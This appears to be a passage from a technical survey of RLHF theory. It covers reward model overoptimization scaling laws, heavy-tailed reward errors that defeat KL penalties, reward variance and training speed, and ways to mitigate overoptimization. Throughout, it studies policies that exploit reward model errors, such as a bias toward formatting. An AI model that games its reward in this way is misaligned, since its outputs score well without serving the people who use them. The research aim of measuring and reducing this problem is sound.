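Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. Suppose that at each of 200 positions the reference policy gives some token a probability of 0.91, and the trained policy always picks that token. Each token's probability rises by about 10%, but the likelihood ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. The density-ratio bound multiplies the reward model's error by about 9,700, so an error of 0.43 on familiar pairs gives a bound of about 4,200 reward units.

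The bound depends heavily on the choice of coefficient. Suppose instead that each position has two equally likely tokens, and the trained policy raises one from 50% to 55%. The worst-case ratio is still 190 million, but the average ratio is only 7.3, which gives a bound of 0.76. Trained policies often move much further than this. Song and colleagues found KL divergences of 27 to 69 in their experiments.

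### Overoptimization experiments

The use of a gold reward model in place of people goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs without noise. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each one, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Writing D for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold reward R with

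best-of-n: R = D(a − bD)

reinforcement learning: R = D(a − b log D),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and the second at D = e^(a/b − 1). After fitting the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly improved on chance. Four passes over the same data did not help, but four times as much new data did.

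Direct alignment methods produce a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing an imperfect reward model does not always reduce quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, the gold reward still rises, though only by a fixed share of the rise in learned reward. They attribute the observed decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data.

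*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, the paper recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With M comparisons, this peak grew roughly as √(log M), which rises by only 40% over the paper's range of M. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, and √(log M) fit significantly better than log M only for the two larger models with noiseless labels.

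Their explanation treats the rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a share p is relevant to a given prompt. The largest of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log N) on average, and a separate argument limits the gain at a KL divergence of K to s√(2K). Together these give

gain over the reference policy ≤ s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

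The allowed KL divergence should therefore grow like log M. The experiment supports the formula better than the derivation, because none of the responses in the test had appeared in a comparison. All the gains therefore came from generalization, which the derivation represents only through p. The formula is consistent with the 1/√n rates of earlier sections, because those rates describe the distance from a fixed comparison policy, while here the best achievable policy keeps improving as the data grow.

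Huang and colleagues ask whether overoptimization occurs because the data lack information or because algorithms use the data badly. The limit that Aouad and colleagues prove comes from a lack of information, since it applies to every policy a learner could compute from the comparisons. When quality peaks and then falls, the algorithm causes the fall, because a learner could have stopped at the peak.

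In some recent experiments, quality levels off instead of falling. Wang and colleagues trained their policies for 600 steps with a KL weight of β = 0.005. The learned reward kept rising while the gold reward plateaued, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. Independent noise would keep this share constant, but in one run the share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so the policy was increasingly exploiting systematic errors.

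Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty but have little direct evidence for this. In the single run with a weaker penalty (β = 0.001), the gold reward fell by 0.067, which is within the range of the main runs.

The systematic errors differed between reward models. Removing formatting from the responses eliminated 35% of the unmatched gain for the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen model, but at most 4% under the Llama model. In three publicly released model series, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, the prevalence of formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during DPO and then stayed flat in the final stage, which used no reward model.

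### Heavy-tailed errors

The theorems in earlier sections assume that rewards lie in a fixed range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without this assumption, a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the learned reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference policy. A new policy can raise the share of responses with errors above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000. This raises its average learned reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. The true quality of its responses hardly changes, since 99.9% of them are as before. Making errors above a million more common instead can give the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1,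 a KL divergence of 0.01 could raise the average error by only about 0.14.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy's average true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that true quality has no upper limit and the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models. The rewards that Starling 7B gave to text from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, though its rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which is too little gain for that much divergence to make the sequence an easy exploit. But errors that favor length or formatting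 are unlikely to be independent of quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

The policy bounds also assume that the learner finds the policy with the highest objective. Policy-gradient training climbs towards it in small steps, and the objective is not concave even when every response has its own adjustable logit. In that simple case, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the logit of response y is

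π(y | x) · ( r(x, y) − average reward under π ).

The length of the whole gradient is therefore at most the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own responses. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce, training makes almost no progress at first, even if the model ranks those responses perfectly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to ordinary language models. It proves that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least of order V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward under the starting policy. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying all rewards by a constant also changes V, so the paper puts all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

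In their experiments, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained against several reward models, with a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward.

| Reward model | Variance V | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking with compressed gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
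| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the compressed gaps ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first two epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with V and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to including a model built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where learned rewards stop helping sooner and can reduce the true reward. For best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

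Benchmarks show the same limitation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that accuracy strongly predicts performance in best-of-n sampling but is necessary, not sufficient, for success in RLHF training. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges with similar benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The learned reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's quality collapsed.

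### A bound on the trained policy

The January 2026 analysis by Li and colleagues accounts for the optimizer. It uses algorithmic stability, the property that replacing one training prompt barely changes the trained policy's penalized reward on any prompt. A policy trained by a stable algorithm does about as well on new prompts as on its training prompts.

With n prompts and T steps of gradient ascent, the suboptimality on the penalized objective is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2). If each step uses a single random prompt, the first term becomes T^(−1/8). Reaching the 1/√n rate then takes about n⁴ steps, or about 10¹⁸ for InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts. The guarantee applies to the step with the smallest gradient over all the prompts, and a developer would have to calculate these gradients separately to find that step.

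The analysis assumes known, linear rewards and also makes assumptions about which feature directions the training prompts cover. If they cover every direction, the optimum on those prompts is exactly the true weight vector θ*. If they cover only some, Li and colleagues require every feature vector to lie within a distance of order 1/n of the covered directions. A rare prompt with its own feature direction, as in Das and colleagues' example, violates this condition.

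The rate is described as independent of dimension, but the constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance. When features have length at most 1 and the prompts cover r directions, that eigenvalue cannot exceed 1/r, so its inverse is at least r. For rewards between −1 and 1, β = 1, 1,000 covered directions and 31,000 prompts, the bound at 95% confidence exceeds 200. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agree with the predicted 1/√n rate, but not with a constant of this size.

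### Why training works when the bounds are empty

One possible reason is that most feature directions hardly matter. In the proof of Lemma 3.1, d is only an upper limit on the sum of m/(m + λ) over the eigenvalues m of the data covariance. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces d with this kind of sum, called the ridge effective dimension, in a bound for models that learn from their own judgments. If the j-th eigenvalue is 1/j² and λ = 0.001, the sum over 4,096 directions is about 49. Using 49 in place of d lowers the bound from 24 to 2.6, or to 0.2 with √κ, before adding the error that λ introduces. Whether real reward models have such eigenvalues is an empirical question. The sparse reward models of Yao and colleagues are only weak evidence that they do, because the number of features used grew with the data. A low effective dimension also does not help with responses that differ from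 the compared ones in ways the comparisons did not cover.

A good starting model may help more with coverage. A policy that keeps the best of 16 reference responses has an average density ratio of about 8.3, so a reward error of 0.43 on familiar pairs shifts the estimate of its value by at most 0.8. But a learner without pessimism may still choose another policy that is less well covered. A good starting model also helps optimization. Razin and colleagues prove that, in an idealized case with a suitable reward model, the policy can learn a good response in a time inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. The very large density ratios of trained policies may also overstate the danger. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same optimization, and they note that a policy can change in ways that affect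 neither the learned nor the true reward.

Collecting fresh comparisons reduces overoptimization but does not remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, with a gold model labeling new responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted that k rounds would add b·D·log k to the gold reward, so the second round would add 0.69bD and the fourth 0.29bD.

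Wolf and colleagues found that training on the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives they tried. Kim and colleagues' theory uses only the newest batch, but it assumes that each batch is large enough on its own. Fresh data cannot be the whole explanation, since most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had not yet had any preference training.

Early stopping also helps. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping sooner, and Razin and colleagues describe training for only a few epochs as common practice. But the learned reward usually keeps rising, so it does not show when to stop.

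Developers can test a trained policy directly by having people compare its responses with the starting model's. For 20 saved versions of a policy, about 1,300 independent comparisons each are enough to measure all 20 win rates to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on d, κ or coverage, because the test does not predict a policy's quality from the reward model's error. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the version that tests best can therefore succeed even when no earlier bound guaranteed it. The test works only if its prompts resemble those of real users and the judges can recognize a bad answer.
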